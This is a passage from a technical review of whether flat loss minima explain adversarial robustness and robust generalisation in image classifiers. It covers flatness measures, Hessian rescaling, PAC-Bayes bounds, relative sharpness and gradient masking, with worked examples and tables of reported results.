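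Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then generated one adversarial example per training image and trained the network for 200 more epochs on both. The adversarial examples stayed fixed, whereas adversarial training usually regenerates them as the network learns. The network trained only on ordinary images had the smoothest loss plot, and the one trained on single-step adversarial examples had the sharpest, although Prabhu and colleagues had expected the added examples to flatten the loss. The network trained on single-step examples had 75% accuracy under the single-step attack but only 12% under PGD. Prabhu and colleagues warned that starting from an already trained network might have affected the plots.

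In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture. Under attack, the ordinary network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 44.71%, yet both loss surfaces looked wide and flat in weight space. They don't mention adversarial examples when describing these plots, so the plots may show the loss on unattacked images. Even accurate plots of that loss would provide little information about the robust loss. Both studies also compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, but explaining the gap requires comparing adversarially trained networks with one another.

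### Average-case and worst-case flatness

Stutz and colleagues replaced the plots with two numbers. Both limit the weight change $v$ in proportion to the weights, one layer at a time. If $w_l$ and $v_l$ are the parts of $w$ and $v$ in layer $l$, the allowed changes are

$$V_\xi(w)=\{\,v:\ \|v_l\|_2\le \xi\,\|w_l\|_2\ \text{ for every layer } l\,\}.$$

With $\xi=0.5$, the change in each layer can be half as long as the layer's own weight vector. Average-case flatness is the mean rise in robust loss over random changes from this set, and worst-case flatness is the largest rise:

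$$F_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{v\in V_\xi(w)}\big[\rho(w+v)\big]-\rho(w),\qquad
F_{\text{worst}}=\max_{v\in V_\xi(w)}\rho(w+v)-\rho(w).$$

Lower numbers mean flatter. Subtracting $\rho(w)$ keeps a network from counting as sharp merely because its loss is already high.

Stutz and colleagues computed both numbers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, in batches of 128. For the average case, they drew ten random weight changes per batch with $\xi=0.5$ and ran 20 steps of PGD against each changed network. For the worst case, they changed the images and the weights together. Each of 20 steps moves both in directions that raise the loss, then brings each back within its limit. They ran this search ten times per batch and kept the worst result. The relative size was 0.003. (The main paper's set-up gives 0.00075, but its tabulated values match the supplement's results for 0.003.)

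The worst-case search runs on each batch separately, so it can find a different weight change for each one. The average of the true per-batch maxima is at least as high as the worst loss that any single change could cause on all 1,000 images. But the search can miss the true maximum, so the reported number can be higher or lower than the worst case for the whole set.

For a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18, Stutz and colleagues measured an average-case flatness of 1.21 and a worst-case flatness of 6.48. The worst-case number varies considerably between training runs, and retraining the same network gave 5.1. The two measures can also rank networks differently. A network trained with AutoAugment, which applies strong random distortions to the training images, was flatter in the worst case than one trained with additional unlabelled images (0.69 against 1.20) but less flat on average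 (0.49 against 0.32).

### The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the rescaling objection

Another common measure is the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the curvature is $u^\top H u$, and its highest value over all directions is the largest eigenvalue,

$$\lambda_{\max}=\max_{\|u\|_2=1}u^\top H u.$$

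The full Hessian $H$ of a network with millions of weights is too large to store, but a program can estimate $\lambda_{\max}$ by repeatedly computing the product of $H$ and a vector without storing $H$.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the curvature can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Their argument uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input. This rescaling changes the curvature but not the accuracy, the robust accuracy or the robust generalisation gap.

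Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and should output 1 when the input is 1. With squared error, its loss is

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2,$$

which is zero wherever $ab=1$. At any such point, the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1\\ 1 & a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's determinant is $a^2b^2-1=0$, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries, $a^2+b^2$. The zero eigenvalue is for the direction along the curve $ab=1$, where the loss does not change. The largest eigenvalue is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$, although both networks multiply their input by 1.

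Dinh and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU network, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. Worst-case sharpness within a fixed radius can also differ between equivalent minima. In the two-weight example, a move of length 0.1 from $(10,\,0.1)$ can set $b$ to zero and raise the loss from 0 to 0.5, while a move of the same length from $(1,1)$ raises it to at most 0.011. The volume of the low-loss region around a minimum does not work as a measure either, because it is infinite for every minimum whose layers are not zero.

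Dinh and colleagues objected to these definitions of flatness, but they accepted that, among the minima training finds in practice, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

### Perturbations sized relative to each layer

Relative perturbations remove the difference between $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. Treat $a$ and $b$ as two layers, and write the changed weights as $a(1+s)$ and $b(1+t)$, with $s$ and $t$ between $-\xi$ and $\xi$. Since $ab=1$, the loss after the change is

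$$\tfrac12\big((1+s)(1+t)-1\big)^2,$$

which contains neither $a$ nor $b$. With $\xi=0.1$, the worst rise is 0.022 and the average rise for uniformly random $s$ and $t$ is 0.0033, at both points. The limits on the absolute changes adjust to the weights. At $(10,\,0.1)$, $a$ can move by 1 but $b$ only by 0.01.

Stutz and colleagues checked this on a real network by multiplying the weights of all its convolutional layers by 0.5 or by 2. Batch normalisation after each of these layers puts every feature on a standard scale, so the multiplication has almost no effect on the output. If the loss is the same at $cw$ as at $w$, differentiating twice shows that the Hessian at $cw$ is $1/c^2$ times the Hessian at $w$. Doubling the weights should therefore divide the Hessian's largest eigenvalue by four, and halving them should multiply it by four, which is close to what they measured.

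| Network | Robust test error, PGD-20 (%) | Largest eigenvalue | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights × 0.5 | 60.9 | 7936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| Original | 61.0 | 1990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weights × 2 | 61.0 | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

The largest eigenvalue varies by a factor of almost 16 between networks that behave the same. Stutz and colleagues attribute the small differences in the two flatness measures to randomness in computing them.

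Per-layer sizing does not neutralise every rescaling. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, each with incoming weights of length 1. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but raises the length of the layer's weight vector from 1.41 to 10.05. A relative change of 0.1 can then be 1.005 long instead of 0.14, which is enough to erase the other unit's incoming weights. This case is contrived, but it means that the measures are safest for comparing networks with the same architecture and similar training.

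### Why random and adversarial changes differ in size

The worst case is far more sensitive than the average case because a random change almost entirely misses the sharpest directions. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for small changes the loss is approximately quadratic:

$$\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\approx\tfrac12\,v^\top H v=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i c_i^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and $c_i$ is the component of $v$ along the $i$-th eigenvector. If $v$ has length $r$, the squares $c_i^2$ add up to $r^2$. The worst change puts its whole length into the direction with the largest eigenvalue. A random change spreads its length evenly over all $N$ directions, so each $c_i^2$ averages $r^2/N$. Hence

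$$\text{worst rise}\approx\tfrac12 r^2\lambda_{\max},\qquad
\text{average rise}\approx\tfrac12 r^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{N},$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues.

Suppose a network has a million weights, and the Hessian of its loss has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and all the others equal to 0.01. The trace is about 11,000, so the average eigenvalue is 0.011. The worst change to the weights raises the loss about 91,000 times as much as a random change of the same length. A random change would have to be about 300 times as long to cause the same rise.

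With per-layer sizes, the average depends on the layers separately. If layer $l$ has $n_l$ weights and $H_l$ is its block of the Hessian, then

$$F_{\text{avg}}\approx\tfrac12\,\xi^2\sum_l \|w_l\|_2^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H_l)}{n_l}.$$

Multiplying a layer's weights by $c$, with a compensating change elsewhere, multiplies $\|w_l\|_2^2$ by $c^2$ and divides $\mathrm{tr}(H_l)$ by $c^2$. The two factors cancel, so the rescaling objection does not apply to this measure.

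*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that random changes to a trained network's weights clearly raised its robust loss only at a relative size of about 1, while adversarial changes raised it much more at 0.005. Stutz and colleagues tried sizes from 0.25 to 1 for random changes and from 0.00075 to 0.005 for adversarial ones. If the size is too small, ordinary fluctuations during training hide changes in flatness, and if it is too large, the worst-case loss becomes too high to compare networks meaningfully.

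A change half as long as the weights is too large for the quadratic formula to be reliable. The formula predicts that doubling $\xi$ multiplies the average rise by four. In the plots of Stutz and colleagues, the largest values across networks are roughly 0.4 at $\xi=0.25$, 2 at $\xi=0.5$ and 20 at $\xi=1$, so the second doubling multiplies them by about ten. Average-case flatness therefore describes a wide region around the weights, and the trace of the Hessian is only a rough guide to it. The worst case also departs from the formula because training does not bring the gradient exactly to zero, especially on test images. An adversarial weight change can follow the remaining slope upward, while random changes go up and down it equally often.

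### Which loss and which images

The ordinary loss can be flat in a direction where the robust loss is steep. If a pixel in an image has value zero, a linear classifier's weight on that pixel has no effect on the score for the unattacked image, so the ordinary loss is flat in that direction. Once the attacker can brighten the pixel, the weight affects the score, and the robust loss can rise steeply as the weight grows. Across the networks that Stutz and colleagues studied, average-case flatness of the ordinary loss had a correlation of 0.27 with robust test loss, compared with 0.85 for flatness of the robust loss.

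Stutz and colleagues measured flatness mainly on test images, whereas the curves in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* use training images. This choice matters if the aim is to predict how a network will do on new images. Flatness must then be measured on the training set, because the robust loss on test images already measures how well the network generalises. When Stutz and colleagues repeated the average-case measurement on 1,000 training images, it still tracked robust test loss, but less closely.

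Computing a Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed can understate the curvature of the robust loss. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) assumes that each image has a single worst change for any given weights. Under that assumption, Danskin's theorem justifies holding the attack fixed to compute the gradient, as adversarial training does, but not to compute the second derivative. For example, let the loss be $\tfrac12w^2+w\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$, with one weight $w$ and one input change $\delta$. The attacker's best choice is $\delta=w$, so the robust loss is $w^2$, with a curvature of 2. Holding $\delta$ at 0, the best choice when $w=0$, gives $\tfrac12w^2$, with a curvature of 1. Fixing the attack never overstates the curvature, because the resulting loss equals the robust loss at the current weights and is never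 higher elsewhere.

The robust loss may also have no second derivative at some points. In the linear example with a limit of 0.4, it stays constant as the third weight falls from 0.5 to 0, then rises once the weight becomes negative. A Hessian computed at 0.5 does not reveal this kink. At exactly zero, every allowed change to the third input value is equally bad, and Cao and colleagues point out that the robust loss may not be smooth in such cases. Stutz and colleagues computed the Hessian on unattacked images. This does not affect the rescaling demonstration, but it makes the eigenvalues they report a poor measure of robust flatness.

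### A flat path to a collapsed network

Rerunning the attack is not enough if the attack is too weak. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives an example from single-step training, where robustness to PGD can suddenly collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, every 100 batches, saved the current weights and a running average weighted toward recent values. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their accuracy on unattacked images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed at 44 to 46% under PGD-10 throughout.

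Pan then measured the loss and the robustness along the straight line between the two sets of weights,

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. At every point, Pan reran the single-step attack used in training. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths to collapsed weights, however, the network lost 69 to 77% of its PGD-10 robustness, mostly beyond $\alpha\approx0.6$. By the training loss these paths are nearly flat, but under a stronger attack they lead off a cliff.

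The single-step attack had stopped finding inputs that fooled the model. During the collapse, the cosine similarity between its direction and that of PGD fell from 0.82 to zero. Even three-step PGD was misleading, since accuracy under it rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. Measuring flatness with either weak attack would not have revealed the problem. Pan also recomputed the batch normalisation statistics from 4,096 training images before evaluating the averaged weights. Without this step, the averaged weights performed no better than chance.

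Pan proposes that the training loss has almost no gradient along these paths, so random noise can move the weights out of the robust region, while averaging the weights cancels most of the drift. The measurements support the first part of this explanation better than the second. The argument about averaging assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, and Pan notes that this assumption fails for plain single-step training, the method used in the path experiment. Resetting the weights to their average does not fix that method.

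Resetting the weights to their average does help a modified single-step method that Pan designed to keep the average robust. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of four collapsed when Pan reset the weights whenever validation robustness fell more than 8 points below its best value. The mean AutoAttack accuracy of the runs with resets was 50.45%. In a control run, a reset at a fixed epoch worked almost as well on a seed that would otherwise have collapsed, which suggests that the averaged weights matter more than the exact trigger. Four runs are too few to show that the method is reliable, and Pan calculates that the result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

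## Why a flat minimum might be expected to generalise

Flatness concerns a change in the weights, while the robust generalisation gap concerns a change in the data. Expecting flat minima to generalise therefore requires an argument that connects the two, and the simplest one is visual.

### The picture of a shifted loss

Plot the training loss as a curve over the weights, and suppose that the test loss is the same curve moved slightly sideways. Training ends at the lowest point of the training curve, $w^*$. If the shift is $s$, the test loss at $w^*$ equals the training loss at $w^*+s$, so the gap in loss is

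$$\rho(w^*+s)-\rho(w^*).$$

For a single weight with curvature $h$, a shift of $s$ from the minimum raises the loss by $\tfrac12hs^2$. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 in a wide valley with $h=1$, and by 0.5 in a narrow one with $h=100$.

The argument assumes that the test curve has the same depth and shape as the training curve. It also assumes that the shift between the two curves is small, and no larger in wide valleys than in narrow ones.

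New data shift the loss sideways when the task is to estimate an average. Let each example be a number $x_i$ with loss $\tfrac12(w-x_i)^2$. The training loss is then a parabola centred on the sample average, and the expected test loss is a parabola with the same curvature centred on the true average. With $n$ examples of variance $\sigma^2$, the sideways shift adds $\sigma^2/2n$ to the expected gap. The training parabola is also lower by $\sigma^2/2n$ on average, because the sample average fits its own sample best. Even in this favourable case, the shift accounts for only half of the gap, and flatness cannot reduce the other half, which is a difference in depth.

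In adversarial training the difference in depth is probably much larger. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a ResNet-18 with 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. If the test loss were a shifted copy of the training loss, some nearby weights would give the same small network about 84% robust accuracy on test images. Nobody has found such weights, and even the best RobustBench model reaches only 75.28%, though that figure is measured under AutoAttack.

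The length of the shift is a problem too. Suppose that replacing the training images with new ones changes the slope of the loss at $w^*$ by a fixed amount $g$. The lowest point of the parabola then moves by $g/h$, further in a wide valley than in a narrow one. If the two curves are equally deep, the gap is

$$\tfrac12h\left(\frac{g}{h}\right)^2=\frac{g^2}{2h}.$$

If the slope is held at $g=1$, the gap is 0.5 for curvature $h=1$ and 0.005 for $h=100$, so in this case the flat minimum generalises worse. Nothing in the picture implies that the shift, rather than the slope, should stay fixed as the valley widens.

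A guarantee based on flatness alone also has limits. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) studies networks that learn functions of a few combinations of their inputs. In that setting, a bound that covers every minimum whose Hessian trace is below some threshold becomes vacuous once the threshold is high enough. How high depends on the size of the problem and the amount of data, so a minimum can be flatter than another and still have no useful guarantee from this bound.

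### The PAC-Bayes argument

A more formal argument replaces the unexplained shift with random noise. It starts with a probability distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior, chosen before looking at the training data. After training, it adds random noise $u$ to the trained weights $w$. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the expected test error of these noisy networks by their expected training error plus a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from $P$.

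The theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including robust error. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* uses it to explain why its training method works. In this subsection, let $\rho$ be the robust error on the $n$ training images and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ the expected robust error on new ones. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the choice of training images,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho_{\text{test}}(w+u)]\le \rho(w)+\Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\Big\}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/\eta)}{n}}.$$

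(The paper first prints the logarithm outside the division by $n$, but puts it inside a few lines later.) The term in braces is a form of average-case flatness, measured with robust error instead of robust loss. The paper then reasons as follows:

1. Let the noise be Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight, and let the prior be a Gaussian with the same $\sigma$, centred on zero.
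2. Set $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$, so that the noise grows in proportion to the weights. The KL term then depends only on $\alpha$ and is a constant.
3. With that term constant, the flatness term controls the robust generalisation gap.
4. The average rise is no larger than the worst rise, which adversarial weight perturbation reduces during training.

The inequality bounds the average error of networks with noise added to their weights, but the gap concerns the trained network. That network could in principle do worse on new images than the noisy networks do on average. Extending the bound to the trained network requires a further condition, for example that the noise rarely changes the class scores by much.

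The second step also breaks the theorem's condition that the prior not depend on the training data, because the prior's width contains $\|w\|$, which training determines. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) avoids this in a similar proof by fixing a grid of possible widths in advance, proving the bound for each one, and using the width closest to what the trained network needs. This makes the bound only slightly worse, so the gap in the proof can be repaired.

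The size of the constant is a much more serious problem.

### The size of the bound

For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, one centred on $w$ and the other on zero, the KL divergence is

$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}.$$

The paper prints $1/(2\alpha)$, which is much smaller when $\alpha$ is small. And $\alpha$ has to be very small, because it is the noise in each weight relative to the length of the whole weight vector, so with $N$ weights the total length of the noise is about $\alpha\sqrt N$ times the length of that vector.

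A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so $\sqrt N$ is about 3,300. If the noise has a total relative length of 0.005, the size of weight change in the paper's main comparison, then $\alpha$ is about $1.5\times10^{-6}$ and the KL divergence is $2.2\times10^{11}$. Dividing by 50,000 training images gives 4.4 million, whose square root is about 2,100, and multiplying by 4 gives about 8,400. This upper bound on the error rate is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even the misprinted formula would give a penalty of about 10.

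Longer noise lowers the penalty, but not by enough:

| Length of noise relative to the weights | KL divergence | Penalty in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $2.2\times10^{11}$ | 8,400 |
| 0.5 | $2.2\times10^{7}$ | 84 |
| 1 | $5.5\times10^{6}$ | 42 |
| 42 | $3.1\times10^{3}$ | 1 |

Random changes to the weights with the same norm as the weights already clearly raise the robust loss, and noise with 42 times that norm would destroy the trained network. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a similar bound, in which larger noise raises the expected training loss but shrinks the term that depends on the weights' norm.

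With $\alpha$, $N$ and $n$ fixed, the penalty is the same for every network, so the bound is lower for the network whose noisy copies have lower training error. A loose bound could still rank networks correctly in this way, but it does not prove that the network with the lower bound generalises better, because every possible test error satisfies the bound. The argument is a reason to try flattening the loss, but experiments are needed to find out whether it works.

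### Smaller bounds and what they cover

PAC-Bayes bounds can be informative for suitable networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) bounded the test error of small networks for handwritten digits, without an attacker. They centred the prior on the random initial weights and chose the noise for each weight separately by minimising the bound. The bounds were 16% to 22%, while the noisy networks' actual error was 3.2% to 3.5%. The KL divergences were only 5,144 to 8,558. When they trained on random labels, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound to 135%, so this bound detects a network that has only memorised its data.

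Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, obtained the first bounds below 1 for robust error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their networks have noise in the weights and also in the inputs. For any draw of the weights, the classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the most frequent class. This is randomised smoothing, and it comes with a guarantee for each image. If the winning class has probability $p$ under input noise of standard deviation $\sigma_x$, no attack of Euclidean length up to $R$ can change the answer as long as

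$$\Phi^{-1}(p)\ge R/\sigma_x,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma_x=0.5$ and $R=0.25$, the winning class needs a probability of at least 69%. Mustafa and colleagues count every training image that fails this condition as an error, and apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the resulting error rate.

On CIFAR-10 the method worked for a network with 41 million weights, but only with a prior learned from data, which PAC-Bayes permits if the bound itself is computed on other data. With a prior chosen without data, the trained network did no better than guessing. The guarantee covers randomised, input-smoothed networks under L2 attacks, so it does not apply to an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet attacked within 8/255 per pixel value. Mustafa and colleagues also point out that adversarial weight perturbation, though successful in practice, provides no guarantee on robust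 error for new data.

Informative bounds are easier to obtain for a weaker notion of attack. In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) had already obtained them for majority-vote classifiers. Their bounds apply to two error rates. One is the rate of mistakes on randomly sampled perturbations, and the other is the share of images for which at least one perturbation in a sampled set causes a mistake. An attacker who searches for the worst perturbation can cause more errors than either rate measures.

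Xiao and colleagues bound the robust error of the trained network without noise. Changing the weights also changes the worst attack, so they work with the worst margin within the attack limit, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a weight change alters the margin by at most $c$ on every allowed image, it alters the worst margin by at most $c$, even if the worst image changes. This lets them carry over a standard bound by replacing the maximum length of an image, $B$, with $B+\epsilon$. An earlier robust bound by Farnia and colleagues becomes infinite without an assumption about the steepness of the loss. *S2O* (2026) restates that earlier bound as background for a newer training method.

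The new bound is smaller than earlier ones of its kind, but it is still enormous. Xiao and colleagues computed it for VGG-19 networks:

| Dataset | Ordinary gap (points) | Ordinary bound | Robust gap (points) | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13 | $1.33\times10^{4}$ | 9.67 | $3.23\times10^{4}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21 | $1.34\times10^{9}$ | 51.41 | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61 | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | 78.82 | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

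The bounds rise with the gaps. Since the two formulas differ only by $\epsilon$, Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training widens the gap by producing weights with larger layer norms relative to the margin. This is plausible, but three datasets cannot establish it. The bound also contains no measurement of flatness, because the proof uses the layer norms to calculate how much noise the network must tolerate instead of measuring how much it does. All these results concern the final weights, whereas Xu and Zhang derive a PAC-Bayes bound that varies during training.

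### Turning an input change into a weight change

The third argument is algebraic. A network's first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For any change $\delta$ to the input,

$$W(x+\delta)=(W+V)x,\qquad V=\frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2},$$

because $x^\top x=\|x\|^2$ cancels the denominator. The later layers receive the same numbers either way, so attacking the image has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by $V$. If the loss is flat under weight changes, the argument goes, it should also be flat under attacks.

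The linear classifier from the first section provides a check. Its weights were $(2,-1,0.5)$, and an attack with limit 0.1 changed the input $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.4)$ by $(-0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$, lowering the margin from 1.1 to 0.75. Here $V$ is about $(-0.34,\,-0.17,\,-0.23)$. Adding $V$ to the weights and leaving the input unchanged also gives a margin of 0.75.

The relative length of $V$ is at most $\|\delta\|/\|x\|$. For CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 input values has a Euclidean length of 1.74. The values of a typical image have a root mean square of about 0.54, which gives the image a length of about 30. An attack can therefore match a relative change of up to about 0.06 in the first layer's weights, twelve times the 0.005 of the earlier calculation, though most attacks match a smaller change. The identity applies directly only to a fully connected first layer. A convolutional layer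 uses the same weights on every patch of the image, so a single $V$ cannot usually reproduce the attack's effect on all the patches.

The main objection is that $V$ depends on the image. In the example above, $V$ is a negative multiple of $x$, so it lowers the score of every image whose pixel values are not negative. That harms examples with the label $+1$ but increases the margin of examples with the label $-1$. An attacker can therefore use a different $V$ for each image, whereas a real weight change is the same for all of them. For any set of allowed weight changes,

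$$\max_{V}\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell_i(W+V)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{V_i}\ \ell_i(W+V_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. Flatness keeps the left side small, but robustness requires a limit on separate changes like those on the right. If a weight change raises the loss on one image by 1 and lowers it on another by 1, the average is perfectly flat even though an attacker could harm both images.

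The identity does not justify the shifted-loss picture either. Two CIFAR-10 images picked at random differ by about two-thirds of an image's length, so treating a new image as an old one plus a difference would require a weight change about eleven times as large as the largest one an attack needs.

### Relative flatness and confidence

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, deal with the objection by measuring flatness for each image separately. They split the network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a vector of features, and a final weight matrix $w$, which turns the features into class scores. They then apply the identity to $w$. Their measure, relative sharpness, is the squared length of $w$ times the trace of the Hessian with respect to $w$. For the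 cross-entropy loss on one image it has a simple formula:

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\;\|\phi(x)\|^2\;\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j),$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. A low value means that the loss is flat.

The sum measures how uncertain the network is. With two classes it is 0.5 when both have probability 0.5, and about 0.02 when one has probability 0.99. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake gets the same value as an equally confident correct answer if the features have the same length.

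To connect $\kappa$ to attacks, Walter and colleagues assume that $\phi$ moves its output by at most $L$ times the change in the input, and that its output has a length of at least $r$. An attack of Euclidean length $\delta$ then has the same effect as a relative change of at most $L\delta/r$ in the final weights. They expand the loss in powers of this change, drop the first-order term because the network is at a minimum, and obtain

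$$\text{rise in loss}\ \le\ \frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3}{24r^3}\,kmL^6,$$

with $k$ classes and $m$ features. A smaller $\kappa$ allows a longer attack before the loss rises by a given amount. But the second term does not contain $\kappa$, so even perfect flatness guarantees only a limited distance, and that distance shrinks as $1/L^2$. This is why Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local robustness, near the image where they measure it, but not global robustness. They do not offer the bound as a practical guarantee.

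Experiments by Walter and colleagues show that a network can have a flat loss without being robust. Multiplying the final weights by a constant $s>1$ makes the network more confident without changing any of its decisions. The squared length of $w$ grows, but the uncertainty shrinks exponentially, so for large $s$ the loss becomes flatter. They scaled an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 0% at $s=1$ and 93% at $s=100$, as high as without an attack. Yet the adversarial examples found at $s=1$ fooled the scaled networks every time. The flat loss had only kept PGD from finding them, an effect known as gradient masking.

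Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness at each step of the attack on the original network. They found that it first rises, peaks near the decision boundary, where the network is most uncertain, and then falls almost to zero while the loss keeps rising. The attack ends in a large flat region, which they call the uncanny valley, where the network is confident and wrong.

Adversarial training moves these regions further away. *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), an earlier version of the work, tested networks trained with attack limits from 1/255 to 8/255. The networks trained with the larger limits stayed in sharp regions under an attack with a limit of 12/255, but a 50-step attack with a limit of 24/255 still led most of the networks into flat regions with wrong answers.

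The later paper's comparison of an adversarially trained ResNet with an ordinary one bears more directly on whether flatness explains robustness. The adversarially trained network kept its loss low over distances about 20 times as long, but the Hessian traces were similar, at about 1.0 for the adversarially trained network and 0.6 for the ordinary one. The much more robust network was, if anything, slightly sharper by this measure, because adversarial training makes networks less confident.

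### Opazo's objection and repair

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (September 2026), Opazo found an error in the local guarantee. The guarantee drops the first-order term, which is valid only if the loss gradient is zero for the image under attack. At a minimum of the training loss, only the average gradient must be zero, so individual images can have nonzero gradients that cancel out.

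Three training examples are enough to show that the formula of Walter and colleagues can underestimate how much the loss rises when an input changes. All three have the single feature $x=1$, two have label 1, and one has label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, for example with weights 0 and $\ln 2$ for the two classes. For an example with label 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to $x$ is $-\tfrac13\ln2\approx-0.231$, so lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by about 0.0023. The formula puts this rise at no more than 0.000011, which is too low by a factor of more than 210. If the permitted rise is 0.0001, the formula certifies every change up to 0.03 as safe, although a change of 0.01 can raise the loss by 23 times that amount.

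The error also matters in real networks. In five trained ResNets, Opazo moved the features of 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For moves of 0.1% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case, and the missing first-order term was typically 10.6 times as large as that term. This is expected for small moves, because a linear term shrinks more slowly than a quadratic one.

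Opazo's second objection is that $\kappa$ can change while the network's predictions stay the same. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class adds the same number to every score, which doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the scores. But it does change the squared length $\|w\|^2$. In the small example, replacing the weights $(0,\,0.69)$ with $(10,\,10.69)$ leaves every prediction the same and multiplies $\kappa$ by about 450. Relative flatness was meant to overcome the rescaling objection, but $\kappa$, a simplified version of it, changes under this different transformation. In practice the effect is usually mild. In five ResNets trained in the normal way, $\kappa$ was at first 10 to 12% above the lowest value that such a shift could give, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, brought it close to that value.

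Subtracting the average class vector from every class's weights removes this dependence and gives the smallest value of $\kappa$ among equivalent weights. To repair the guarantee as well, Opazo keeps the first-order term. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, then for any change $v$ to the features,

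$$\text{rise in loss}\ \le\ \|g\|\,\|v\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|v\|^2.$$

Both $g$ and $D$ stay the same when every class's weights shift by the same vector. In the three-example case, $\|g\|=0.231$, $D=0.693$ and $\|v\|=0.01$, so the limit is 0.002317, just above the true rise of 0.002316. The inequality held in all 71,680 measurements on the ResNets. The limit was within about 4% of the true rise for the smallest moves, but typically 38 times too high for moves of 1% of the features' length.

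The repaired bound limits changes to the features. Converting it into a limit on changes to the image still requires a value for $L$, which is hard to estimate usefully for a deep network. The bound also no longer depends on how flat the loss is at the image, because its first term depends on the slope and $D$ limits the curvature everywhere.

Neither objection applies to the uncanny valley. Walter and colleagues observed it directly, without using the bound, and the weights stay fixed during an attack, so $\|w\|^2$ multiplies the flatness measure by the same number at every point on the path.

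## Whether flatness and the gap move together across trained models

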